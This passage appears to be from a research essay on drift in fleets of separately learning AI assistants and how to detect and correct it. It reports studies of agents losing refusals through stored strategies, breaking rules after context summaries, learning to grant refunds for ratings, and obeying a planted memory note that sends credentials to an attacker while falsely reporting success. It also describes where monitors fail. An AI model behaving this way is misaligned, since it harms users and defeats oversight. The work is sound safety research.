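# Detecting and correcting drift across many AI instances that each learn separately

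## What changes when every copy of an AI system learns on its own

Drift is unwanted change, after deployment, in how an AI system tends to behave. An assistant that learns its user's filing habits has changed in a way its developers and users wanted, but if over the same months it also stops asking before it deletes files, it has drifted. Correcting drift means noticing such a change and undoing it. The first chat assistants built on large language models rarely needed this because they did not change between releases. Many of today's assistants do change between releases, and they change separately for each user.

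An instance is one deployed copy of an AI system, together with the memory, files or weight changes it has accumulated. A fleet is all the instances in use at the same time that start from the same base model (the shared set of trained weights). When each instance learns on its own, the instances no longer behave alike, so a developer who wants to know whether something has gone wrong has to check the fleet rather than a single model.

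### From one frozen model to many trajectories

A language model is a network of units whose connections have numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights, and afterwards the developer stops adjusting them, which leaves the model frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user who praises an answer in a chat doesn't change the weights. A frozen model draws each answer from a probability distribution, so two people who type the same question may get different replies, but the distribution for that question is the same for everyone and on every day.

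Safety testing relies heavily on all copies of a system behaving the same way, which lets one evaluation cover them all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a fixed system, the developer releases it, and the test report stays valid until the developer releases another version.

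A system that goes on adapting after release does what researchers call continual learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of it, according to where the adaptation resides:

- **CL1, within a session.** The context window, the stretch of text a model reads before each reply, fills up with earlier turns, and later replies depend on them. The effect disappears when the session ends.
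- **CL2, through an external store.** The system writes information in one session and reads it in later ones, while its weights stay fixed. Chatbot memories belong here, and so do the files that an agent (a system that acts through software tools) edits for its own later use.
- **CL3, through changed parameters.** The weights themselves, or the way the system's parts connect, change in response to what happens during deployment, and the change persists.

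Memory here means CL2 memory, which is text or data that an instance stores in one session and reads in later ones. At CL3, an instance often gets its own weights through an adapter, a small set of added weights (usually of a type called LoRA) that changes a model's behaviour without altering the base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning that a user orders and new versions that a developer releases, because neither is continuous or autonomous. Several commercial services are borderline cases.

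Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that memory can cause harm even if the model's weights never change. An agent might usefully remember which folder a certain report belongs in. It could also store a conclusion about who counts as a person, and its trained disposition to be helpful and harmless to people would then apply to a different set of beings. Herd presents this as a possibility, not something he has observed, but the mechanism requires only a model that reads its own notes.

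Pacchiardi and colleagues use one notation for all three levels. They write z for a system's internal state after a given turn of a given session. The state includes anything through which past turns can affect later ones: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and system parameters. After each turn, an update mechanism produces a new state from the input x, the system's output y and the feedback r from its surroundings. The system draws its answer to the next input from the distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the answer depends only on x.

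To describe a fleet, the notation needs one more index. Let i number the instances, let t count turns across all sessions, and call the update mechanism U:

z(i, t+1) = U( z(i, t), x(i, t), y(i, t), r(i, t) )

All instances in the fleet share the mechanism U and the same starting state, but each receives input from its own user, tasks and tools. One release therefore produces as many trajectories as there are instances.

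An instance's replies affect what its user asks next, and an agent that picks its own tools also picks what it will read. Because the replies are partly random, even two instances that receive the same first request may write different notes about it and continue from those notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that small differences could sometimes grow exponentially, as they do in weather. They argue this by analogy with dynamical systems, and experiments would have to show how far real instances move apart.

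The state is too large and too specific to each system to compare directly, so the same researchers use a behavioural profile, a summary of what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). Systems with different states can have nearly the same profile, as when two assistants' memories differ only in their users' addresses. Drift is a change in the profile in an unwanted direction.

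The Oxford Martin post uses a thought experiment to show how such drift could happen without an attack. An imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, updates its weights from user reactions. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. Over thousands of interactions, CodeBot's threshold for refusing shifts. CodeBot is a single model that learns from all its users. Suppose instead that each customer had a separate copy, and that the copy at a penetration-testing firm got this pushback every week while the copy at a school never did. An evaluator who tested only the school's copy would find its refusals intact and would not learn whether the firm's copy had changed.

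Learning per user is a design choice. Memory and weight updates can also run centrally, with all users' experience feeding one shared model. The system still changes over time, but it remains a single system.

### What is in use in 2026

Stored memory is now common in AI products. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback with a feature called "auto memory". Developers can also buy memory as a component. Weaviate (2026), a database company, launched a managed service in June, with paid plans starting at $45 a month. The service extracts facts from an application's events, reconciles them with what it has already stored, and keeps each user's memories separate.

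Separately trained weights are much rarer. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's personalisation in April 2025, commenters on Herd's post discussed whether the company had begun to fine-tune a model for each user. One of them, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, thought it almost certainly had not, because of the cost of serving such models. A user's own model, or even just their own adapter, would have to stay on the machine that trained it. The provider could then no longer send each request to whichever machine was free, and much of its hardware would sit idle. The writer Gwern reached the same conclusion from ChatGPT's behaviour. It either recalled a fact from another session or did not, as a system that retrieves stored snippets would, whereas fine-tuning ought to produce blurry recall. Tunguz, an investor, writes that if models update their weights on each user's prompt, the provider has to serve a separate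 model to each person.

These are outsiders' inferences, not disclosures by OpenAI. The cost argument is also weaker for adapters than for whole models, because an adapter is small enough to move between machines that all hold the same base model. Cost therefore discourages per-user weights without ruling them out.

Some firms do train weights for each customer, and most of them are young. Engram (2026), a start-up that shares its name with Weaviate's product but uses a different technique, launched in June with $98 million. It trains models to study an organisation's documents in advance and compress them into a memory "unique to each customer". Microsoft is testing the models within Microsoft 365, and the software firms Notion and Harvey are also trying them. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview page from one of Engram's investors, describes the approach as putting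 a team's knowledge directly into the weights. An Engram job advertisement mentions storage for "per-user model weights", which is better evidence that the company plans to offer weights for each user than that it already does.

Other firms keep people involved in the learning process. *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, describes a start-up that retrains open models on feedback from each business's own application, with lawyers or doctors setting the criteria for a good answer. Inc. Russia reports that Noeri builds company-specific systems that revise their instructions, reorder their use of tools and sometimes retrain individual models, and that submit proposed changes to the customer's staff for approval. Neither approach quite fits the autonomous learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind, but both leave different customers with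 different systems.

Models with separate weights for each user are mostly small. Personal AI trains a model of roughly 120 million parameters on each user's messages and meetings, according to YesPress, and Me.bot advertises a "lifelong personal model" that stores a user's memories in a neural network. Apple lets app developers update a model on the user's device, and gives the example of an app that learns to suggest someone's usual coffee. None of these is a general-purpose assistant as large as ChatGPT or Claude, and no large provider of such assistants appears to train separate weights for each user.

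A fleet of a million AI instances today is therefore very likely one frozen base model with a million separate memories. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives a plausible reason why learning through memory came first. Learning through stored notes and revised instructions takes relatively few resources and is easy to inspect and reverse. Teams want answers about forgetting, poisoned data, auditing and rollback before they let a deployed model routinely change its own weights.

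### Why drift looks easy to correct

One can argue that drift after deployment is not much of a problem for a single system. People rarely state this argument in full, but current proposals rely on parts of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post suggests limits on how far a deployed model may drift from the state in which it was evaluated, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when a monitor raises an alarm. The full argument needs four premises.

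1. A known good reference exists, something trustworthy with which to compare the system.
2. Tests can detect departures from that reference.
3. Detection comes before serious harm.
4. Restoring the reference is possible and affordable.

If all four premises hold, drift is a maintenance problem, and the developer notices it and restores the tested version. Each premise is plausible for one system but implicitly depends on there being only one.

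The tested release is a good reference for detecting drift in a single system, because every user has that release or, at worst, one changed descendant of it. In a fleet, the developer still has the base model, and it is as trustworthy as it ever was, but no instance should match it any more. An assistant that has learned a firm's procedures differs from the base model in many ways, nearly all of them wanted. The useful comparison would be with the state the assistant should have reached given its history, but no evaluator has tested that state.

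When all users share a single system, testers can spend their whole budget on it, repeat the tests until the noise averages out and apply the result to every user. That result may not carry over once each copy learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every adaptation step would be ideal, as researchers can do with systems that learn a sequence of well-defined tasks, but they judge this infeasible when general-purpose systems learn individually for each user. Monitoring tools can also become outdated. A monitor that developers calibrated on the released model may raise alarms over things an instance has since learned to handle properly, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

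Detecting faults early depends on pooling many users' experience. When everyone talks to the same model, the developer hears daily about a fault that any one user would meet once in several years, and the first complaint lets the developer protect everyone else. Instances that learn separately can develop different faults, so a complaint about one instance may not apply to any other, and the first user harmed by a fault has no earlier complaint to serve as a warning.

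Engineers can restore a single system by directing traffic back to the earlier version, though they lose whatever the system has learned since. For a fleet, they have three options. A reset returns an instance to the base model and erases everything useful it has learned for its user. A rollback returns it to its own earlier snapshot, a saved copy of its state, which helps only if somebody kept one from before the drift began. A patch changes the instance in place and has to work on a million different states. The difficulty also depends on where the learning is stored. The Oxford Martin post compares deleting a harmful document from a store, which is simple, with removing a harmful pattern from weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Even deletion works only if someone has found the right entry and the instance has not written other notes under its influence.

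### A fleet of one million assistants

In a hypothetical fleet, one million assistants start from the same base model, one for each user, and each keeps its own memory. After some months, 100 of them have drifted, each through its own history, and nobody knows which. A drifted assistant misbehaves on one in a thousand relevant queries, meaning queries of the kind where its drift can show. For example, it may have stored a note that its user approves all payments in advance. The relevant queries are then those that involve a payment, and on one in a thousand of them the assistant pays without asking.

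The figures are invented for illustration. In this example, the other 999,900 assistants never misbehave in this way, and anyone who sees the misbehaviour recognises it. Both simplifications make the inspector's work easier than it would be in practice.

One in 10,000 assistants in the fleet has drifted. If all assistants receive relevant queries equally often, the chance that a relevant query chosen at random from across the fleet leads to misbehaviour is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million.

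If a single shared model had the same fault, it would misbehave on one relevant query in a thousand for every user. With a million users each making one relevant query a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day, and its developer would probably hear of it the same day. In the fleet, only the 100 drifted assistants have the fault, so there are 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 incidents a day, or one every ten days, and each drifted assistant goes 1,000 days between incidents on average. The fleet does 10,000 times less harm, but it also produces 10,000 times less evidence, and each incident identifies one assistant and leaves the other 99 undiscovered. This hardly matters if the misbehaviour is misnaming a file, but if it is transferring a company's money without authorisation, a developer would want to find all 100 before the next incident.

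## How far instances with the same starting point move apart

In the fleet of a million assistants, 100 had a fault and the rest had not changed at all. In a real fleet, every instance might instead have drifted slightly in the same direction, or each might have drifted in a different one. A developer's chance of noticing depends heavily on which of these has happened.

### Shared and individual shifts

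Take a behaviour that useful learning should leave alone, such as how often an assistant refuses the plainly harmful requests in a fixed test set. Let B0 be the base model's refusal rate and B(i, t) the refusal rate of instance i at time t. Then:

B(i, t) = B0 + C(t) + D(i, t)

C is the common drift, the shift that all instances share. D is the individual drift, the shift specific to one instance and its history. An evaluator would normally estimate C as the average shift across the fleet, which makes the values of D average zero.

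Suppose that the base model refuses 99% of the test requests, and compare two fleets built on it. In fleet A, every instance now refuses 94%. In fleet B, nine instances in ten still refuse 99%, and one in ten refuses only 49%. The average is 94% in both fleets, so C is −5 percentage points in both. In fleet A, D is zero everywhere. In fleet B, D is −45 points for the drifted instances and +5 for the others, which gives a standard deviation of 15 points. (The others have not really improved by 5 points. They look better only against an average that the drifted instances have pulled down, so the average is a poor estimate of a shared shift when a few instances have moved a long way.)

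Suppose the developer sends one test request to each of 10,000 randomly chosen instances. In either fleet, each reply has a 94% chance of being a refusal, so no analysis of the pooled replies can tell the fleets apart. To do that, the developer has to send several requests to each instance and see whether failures to refuse cluster in particular instances. With two requests per instance, an instance fails both times in 0.36% of cases in fleet A and 2.6% in fleet B.

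The larger the spread of D is relative to the size of C, the less accurately the fleet's average describes any single instance. This ratio is 0 in fleet A and 3 in fleet B. When it is small, the average describes every instance well, and a fleet-level check (a test of the fleet as a whole, using pooled or sampled data) can detect most of what has gone wrong. In the fleet of a million assistants, a faulty assistant's individual drift is about 10,000 times the common drift.

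Researchers have measured drift in many experiments, but mostly as an average, which is evidence about C. Getting evidence about D requires comparing several copies of the same system.

### Drift through memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether a coding agent still refused harmful requests after learning from its own work. The agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, went through a standard set of software-repair tasks three times and wrote strategies based on its experience. Its weights did not change. In a separate test, it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the remaining quarter of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Instructing the agent to treat the strategies as reference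 material and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%.

The effect is large even though nothing in the repair tasks was malicious. But the figures are averages over test requests for one agent with one memory. The experiment doesn't show whether a second copy that had worked on other repairs would have ended up at, say, 50% or 90%.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation, testing it every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A copy that never met this customer might have stayed safe for longer. This is a conjecture, because the paper describes no matched copy without the refund, but the result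 suggests that a single event can affect an agent more than many ordinary conversations.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing two instances, because it tests the same model with different memories. Each of its 105 scenarios combines a professional task with a handful of notes about the user's private life. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to decide how thoroughly to validate a large product catalogue before merging it. The researchers ran every task with no notes, with neutral notes, and with notes that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then measured the rate at which critical settings moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, this rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral notes and between 0.38 and 0.83 with notes that revealed a trait.

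Each comparison used the same model, task and tools, so the difference comes from the memory's content. However, it is an average difference between two kinds of memory and does not show how the difference varies across users. The researchers also repeatedly refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, and they warn that the results measure susceptibility to drift, not how often it occurs in practice.

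Even a small fraction of biased notes could produce nearly the full effect. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in notes written for a different scenario, which shared no wording with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. When three common memory frameworks selected what to store, they often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general directive. All instances in a fleet may run the same framework and therefore make the same kind of mistake, but the resulting behavior depends on the user: an impatient user's assistant will skip validation, while a thrifty user's assistant will pick the cheapest service. A fleet-level check on either behavior alone would average in all the users whose notes don't affect it, diluting the drift.

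### Rules and goals over long sessions

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window can hold, so the software around it periodically replaces the older turns with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after this happens. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did a long stretch of unrelated work before receiving a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule while its full text was in the context window, but after one round of summarising they broke it in 30% of cases.

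Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether their summary included it. Across five models, including runs in which an attacker tried to get the rule dropped, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 cases where it did not. When Chen deleted the rule from GLM-5.1's summary by hand, the model broke the rule in 60% of cases, and it never did so when Chen put the rule back.

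So a cause that all instances share can still produce individual drift. Two copies of one assistant may start the day with the same rule and the same summarising software, and by the afternoon only one of them still has the rule. Chen's 30% doesn't show how often this would happen, because it is an average over nine tasks and over models that behaved very differently (GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after ordinary summarising, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of cases). In a fleet with one base model, the remaining variation depends on the rule, the session and chance.

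Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that the models' training already covers. Checking a fleet with a standard test of harmful requests would therefore cover the norms that instances mostly keep following, but miss the rules they are most likely to stop following, because those differ from customer to customer.

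Conversation length alone can also weaken compliance with rules. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models and found that average compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. Instances with equally long sessions should largely share this kind of drift, so a fleet-level check that included long conversations would have a good chance of finding it.

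Two studies of goal drift ran copies of the same agent through different histories. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the agent manages a simulated investment fund. It is given a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles push it towards a rival goal, such as cutting emissions. A random seed selects the messages, so 20 seeds produce 20 histories. Arike and colleagues scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each run with an undisturbed one, then averaged the scores over the seeds. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, the four models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. An average of 0.51 could come from 20 agents that each drifted about halfway, or from about ten that drifted completely and ten that didn't drift. The average doesn't show which of these happened, although they are very different results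 for a fleet.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with ten seeds and newer models, with more reassuring results. Over 30 steps of the same pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift. Several newer models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and in this setting most models varied considerably from run to run. They concluded that resistance to a drifted history can depend on minor details of the context.

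They also reversed an agent's goal halfway through. Afterwards, agents nearly always pursued either the new goal or the old one in full, so the researchers scored each run as switched or not switched. The runs split into two groups, as in the ten-and-ten case, but mainly by model. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not. Since all instances in a fleet share a base model, this result is weaker evidence of individual drift than a split among runs of one model would be.

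### Drift in the weights

Fine-tuning experiments provide the most direct measurement of spread, although separate weights for each user are still rare. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless sets of general questions and answers, repeating each combination five times and changing only the random seed. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

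Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, so the copies clearly drifted in a common direction, and the differences between them were smaller than this shared drift. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B that had seen the same data scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through it, and some of that difference came from randomness in the replies. This is roughly what one would expect when all copies learn the same thing. Instances in a fleet would each learn from different data, and the experiment doesn't show how much spread that would add. It does suggest that content matters, because harmfulness rose far less when Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of on human-written ones.

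Chance differences in training also limit what an evaluator can conclude from a single instance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers only sampling error in the test. An instance may therefore look like an outlier when it is no further from the rest than a run with a different seed would be. Equal scores can also hide differences between instances. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures both the spread of scores and consistency, which is how often models trained with different seeds give the same answer to the same item. If two instances each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and have no failures in common, their scores are equal but they agree on only 80 requests.

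Drift in weights can also have a threshold. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B step by step while they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless examples. They had already computed a "danger direction", the direction in which weights move when a model is trained on harmful data. The harmless examples moved the weights steadily in this direction. For most of that distance, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, although the weights were moving more slowly by then.

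This was one training run, so it can't show how far instances move apart. But if other models behave similarly, the weights of two instances could drift almost equally far while their behaviour differed greatly, because only one had passed the threshold. Wang and colleagues also found that some training examples push the weights towards danger much more than others, so the risk would differ between users with equally innocent data.

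Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety does not always decline. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and measured safety after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was more harmful on average. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge wrongly marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

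Some of the reported drift may therefore be an artefact of the test. This study also reports averages, but they differ by dataset. An effect that depends on the dataset would appear as common drift if a developer trained every instance on the same data, but much of it would appear as individual drift if each customer supplied their own.

### Sensitivity to small differences

No experiment described here follows many copies of one assistant through the ordinary histories of different users, so the case for wide spread rests partly on theory. Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow two ideas from the study of dynamical systems. One is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, in which the gap between two nearly identical systems grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. After n steps it is about

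gap(n) = gap(0) × e^(λn)

for as long as the gap stays small. The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and small differences grow when it is positive.

A textbook formula produces this behaviour. Let x stand for how readily an assistant acts without asking, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and suppose that each week's experience changes it to

new x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

This rule is useful because it has no randomness and is the same for every instance, though nobody claims that real assistants follow it. An assistant that starts at 0.300 moves to 0.840 and then 0.538, while one that starts at 0.301 moves to 0.842 and then 0.533. The two look nearly the same for the first few weeks, but after eight weeks the first is at 0.448 and the second is at 0.719.

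In this example the gap doubles each week on average (λ is about 0.69). Ten doublings make a factor of about 1,000, so an evaluator who measured the starting value 1,000 times more precisely could forecast only about ten weeks further ahead. If a million assistants started from slightly different values, their average would settle near 0.5 and stay there, so a check on the fleet's average would not show that each assistant was still moving between almost 0 and almost 1.

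Pacchiardi and colleagues think something like this is plausible for systems with memory, because the operations that select, combine and store text are strongly non-linear. Summarising, as in Chen's experiment, might have this effect, since a slight difference in wording could decide whether a rule is kept. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a system's surroundings can make it more or less stable. A user who corrects the assistant whenever it oversteps may keep it steady, but feedback between a learner and its environment can also create new instability.

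### Several stable end states

The other idea is that a system may have more than one attractor, a state it moves towards from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Stored notes can create attractors because they influence the behaviour that later notes record.

Suppose an assistant makes many small payments each week and notes each time whether it asked its user first. Before a new payment, it picks three of the previous week's notes at random and does what most of them record. If a share p of last week's notes record paying without asking, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

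new p = 3p² − 2p³

If an assistant starts with p at 45%, p falls to 43% the next week, then to 39%, 34% and 26%. After seven weeks, the assistant pays without asking less than 2% of the time. For an assistant that starts at 55%, p reaches 98% in the same period. A starting gap of ten percentage points, which may reflect only the difference between a busy first week and a quiet one, leads to opposite habits. If half the fleet starts at each value, the average stays at 50% throughout.

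Here an evaluator can easily predict how the instances will behave from whether they started above or below 50%. The habits are also hard to change. If an assistant that always pays without asking spends one week asking 40% of the time, p falls to 60% and then climbs back.

In testing, a developer finds only the end states that the test histories happen to reach. Every simulated user in a trial may lead the assistant to the careful habit, while some rare kind of real user leads it to the careless one. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single history is enough to prove that another end state exists, but ruling out others would take knowledge of the whole range of possible states. The service agent that learned to hand out refunds may have moved from one end state to another, but a single history can't establish this because nobody knows whether the agent would have stayed in the second.

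### What a measurement would take

Sensitivity and multiple end states are both possible, but no one has measured how common either is in deployed systems, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call an empirical question. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions, so any estimate of how fast real agents drift is rough at best.

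The experiment would be straightforward. Researchers would start 100 copies of one assistant from the same state, give each a different simulated user for several months' worth of sessions, and pause the learning at intervals to put the same 100 test requests to every copy. If every copy had a true refusal rate of 94%, as in fleet A, chance alone would scatter their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Fleet B's scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the two fleets would be easy to tell apart. The experiment would give a first estimate of the ratio of individual to common drift, but only for typical users, because if one instance in 10,000 drifts badly, a sample of 100 copies has about a 1% chance of containing one.

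## What an individual instance can be compared with

Justifying a correction for drift requires a reference that is known to be good. For a single system, the tested release can be that reference. But an instance that has learned its work should differ from that release, from its own past and from the other instances, so a difference from any of them is not in itself a sign of drift.

Suppose two assistants start from the same base model. One works for a security firm whose staff break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The other helps a tutor who teaches computing to schoolchildren. After some months, the developer sends each assistant the same 100 requests for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The base model fulfils 5 of them, and both assistants now fulfil 60. The firm's assistant has learned what its users need,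 but the tutor's has drifted, perhaps because pupils who met a refusal claimed to be security professionals and it stored the claim as a fact.

Pacchiardi and colleagues list two similar changes as undesirable. In one, a coding system becomes fluent in exploits while helping a security researcher. In the other, an attacker wears down a system's refusals with chemistry tutoring requests that look harmless. A firm that sells penetration testing would probably disagree about the first, so people may not even agree on which of the two assistants has drifted.

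### The base model at release

The base model is the easiest reference to keep, since one copy serves the whole fleet, it never changes, and testers already know it well. Comparing an instance with the base model can reveal any change in the tested behaviour, whether sudden or slow, and whether or not the rest of the fleet changed in the same way.

It can't show whether anyone wanted the change. The earlier formula for drift used a behaviour that useful learning should leave alone. For other behaviours it needs one more term, L, for the change that an instance's intended learning should bring:

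change since release = L(i, t) + C(t) + D(i, t)

Both assistants have changed by 55 points. For the firm's assistant, L is 55 and the two drift terms add up to zero, while for the tutor's, L is zero and the drift terms add up to 55. The developer measures only the total change, so sending more test requests would make that measurement more precise but would not separate L from the drift terms.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing only behaviour that no user's learning should change, such as whether an instance passes a user's passwords to strangers. But there are probably fewer such behaviours than there seem to be. For example, many developers would have counted "does not write working exploits" as one before the security firm became a customer.

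### The same instance without its memory

A developer can also run an instance twice on the same task, once with its memory and once without. If everything else is the same, any consistent difference between the runs comes from the memory. Dabas and colleagues used this comparison to measure how notes about users' private lives affected professional tasks.

When the weights are fixed, an instance with an empty memory is the base model with the instance's current tools and instructions. Clearing the whole memory therefore adds little to the previous comparison, except that the developer can do it on the instance's real tasks instead of a standard test. Removing one note at a time is more useful because it shows where a change came from. The developer can't do this with an adapter, which has no separate entries to remove. Switching the adapter off shows only the combined effect of everything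 the instance has learned.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a detector for harmful notes on this principle. It works as follows:

1. The researchers save an agent's state just before it acts. The state includes the task, the history so far and the notes the agent has retrieved (four at a time in their tests).
2. They let the agent continue from there to the end of the task.
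3. They restore the saved state and have another model rewrite one of the notes, taking out any harmful instruction but keeping the useful facts. The agent then continues again with the same tools, surroundings and random seed.
4. They compare the two runs on four yes-or-no questions. Did the next action change? Did an attack that had succeeded now fail? Did a policy violation disappear? Did a task that had failed now succeed?
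5. They run the pair three times, take the majority answer to each question, and repeat the procedure for every other note.

Rewriting a note has an advantage over deleting it here, since an agent that lost the whole note might act differently only because it lacked a fact it needed. Pan and colleagues also discarded pairs in which rewriting had damaged the note's harmless content.

In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five notes. One routine-looking note contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. Another note looks suspicious but has no effect. Only rewriting the routine-looking note prevents the leak, so a filter based on appearance would have picked the wrong one.

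Replaying every task once per note is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues did the replays in advance and trained a small language model to predict the four answers from what is known before the agent acts. On the hardest of their three detection benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of retrieved notes were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless notes, the predictor caught 55% of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model they tried, caught 40%. Per 1,000 notes, the predictor would flag about 23 harmful notes and 96 harmless ones.

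False flags do limited damage if the system rewrites flagged notes instead of deleting them. Separate tests of live defence covered three kinds of attack on three other benchmarks. Attack success rates fell from 20–77% to 3–6%, and agents completed more of their legitimate tasks in every case. But task success collapsed when the system rewrote nearly every note.

These are good results for planted notes, such as forged records of past work or instructions that have no effect until a trigger appears. The tests included no other kind of harmful note. Gradual drift may not come from any single note. The assistant described earlier picks three old notes before each payment and does what most of them record. If two of the three record paying without asking, rewriting either one changes what the assistant does. If all three do, rewriting any one still leaves a majority of two, and the assistant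 pays anyway. Each replay then shows no effect, and all three notes look harmless. The method would therefore detect the habit when two of the notes supported it, but miss it when all three did. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. A developer could rewrite notes in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of notes.

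For the two assistants, replays might trace the change to a note in each memory. The firm's note could record that its staff have written permission to attack their clients' systems, and the tutor's note could record that the user is a security professional. The developer would still have to decide which change is wanted, but could start with the easier question of whether each note is true. Answering the four questions doesn't establish that on its own. Three of them depend on someone having decided what counts as an attack, a violation or a success, and the rewriting model has to classify what in a note is harmful.

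### The instance's own earlier snapshot

Comparing an instance with an earlier snapshot of itself keeps the user and the work roughly constant, so the comparison cancels out much of what the instance has legitimately learned. It is also the best way to find out when a change happened. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested became unsafe between rounds 50 and 60. Comparing snapshots from those rounds would have shown the collapse and narrowed the search to ten conversations.

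Slow change is harder to catch. Suppose the developer compares each assistant with its snapshot from the week before and investigates any change of more than 10 points. The firm's manager explains the work to the assistant on its first day, and within a week it goes from fulfilling 5 exploit requests to 60. The tutor's assistant gains the same 55 points, but at one point a week. Leaving chance variation aside, the developer investigates the firm's assistant, which is doing its job, but never the tutor's.

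Comparing the tutor's assistant with an older snapshot would reveal its drift, since it has moved 12 points after twelve weeks. But an older snapshot also predates more of the useful learning, and the oldest snapshot is the base model. The snapshots themselves are also untested. If one was taken after the drift began, it contains the drift, and an instance that matches it will pass.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose monitors that would forecast an instance's behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs. Developers would train these monitors on simulated histories. A forecast could be a better reference than an old snapshot because it would allow for expected learning, and an instance that departed from it would deserve attention. But a forecast of how an instance will behave may differ from how it should behave. If pupils' claims reliably make the tutor's assistant less likely to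 refuse, a good monitor will forecast that it will fulfil 60 requests, and the assistant will match the forecast even though it has drifted.

### Its peers in the fleet

An instance can be compared with other instances, which provide a reference that stays up to date without anyone maintaining it. If tools or common tasks change, the change affects all instances at once, and one that behaves differently from the rest still stands out. But this comparison can't detect drift that all instances share. In fleet A, all instances had drifted equally, so each one matched its peers perfectly.

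Comparing an instance with its peers should reveal individual drift, but this works less well the more the healthy instances differ. Researchers have studied this problem in federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. Some participants may be faulty and send arbitrary updates, and the server doesn't know which ones. A strange update may come from a faulty participant or from an honest one with unusual data.

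Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that in the worst case no method can avoid an error of at least

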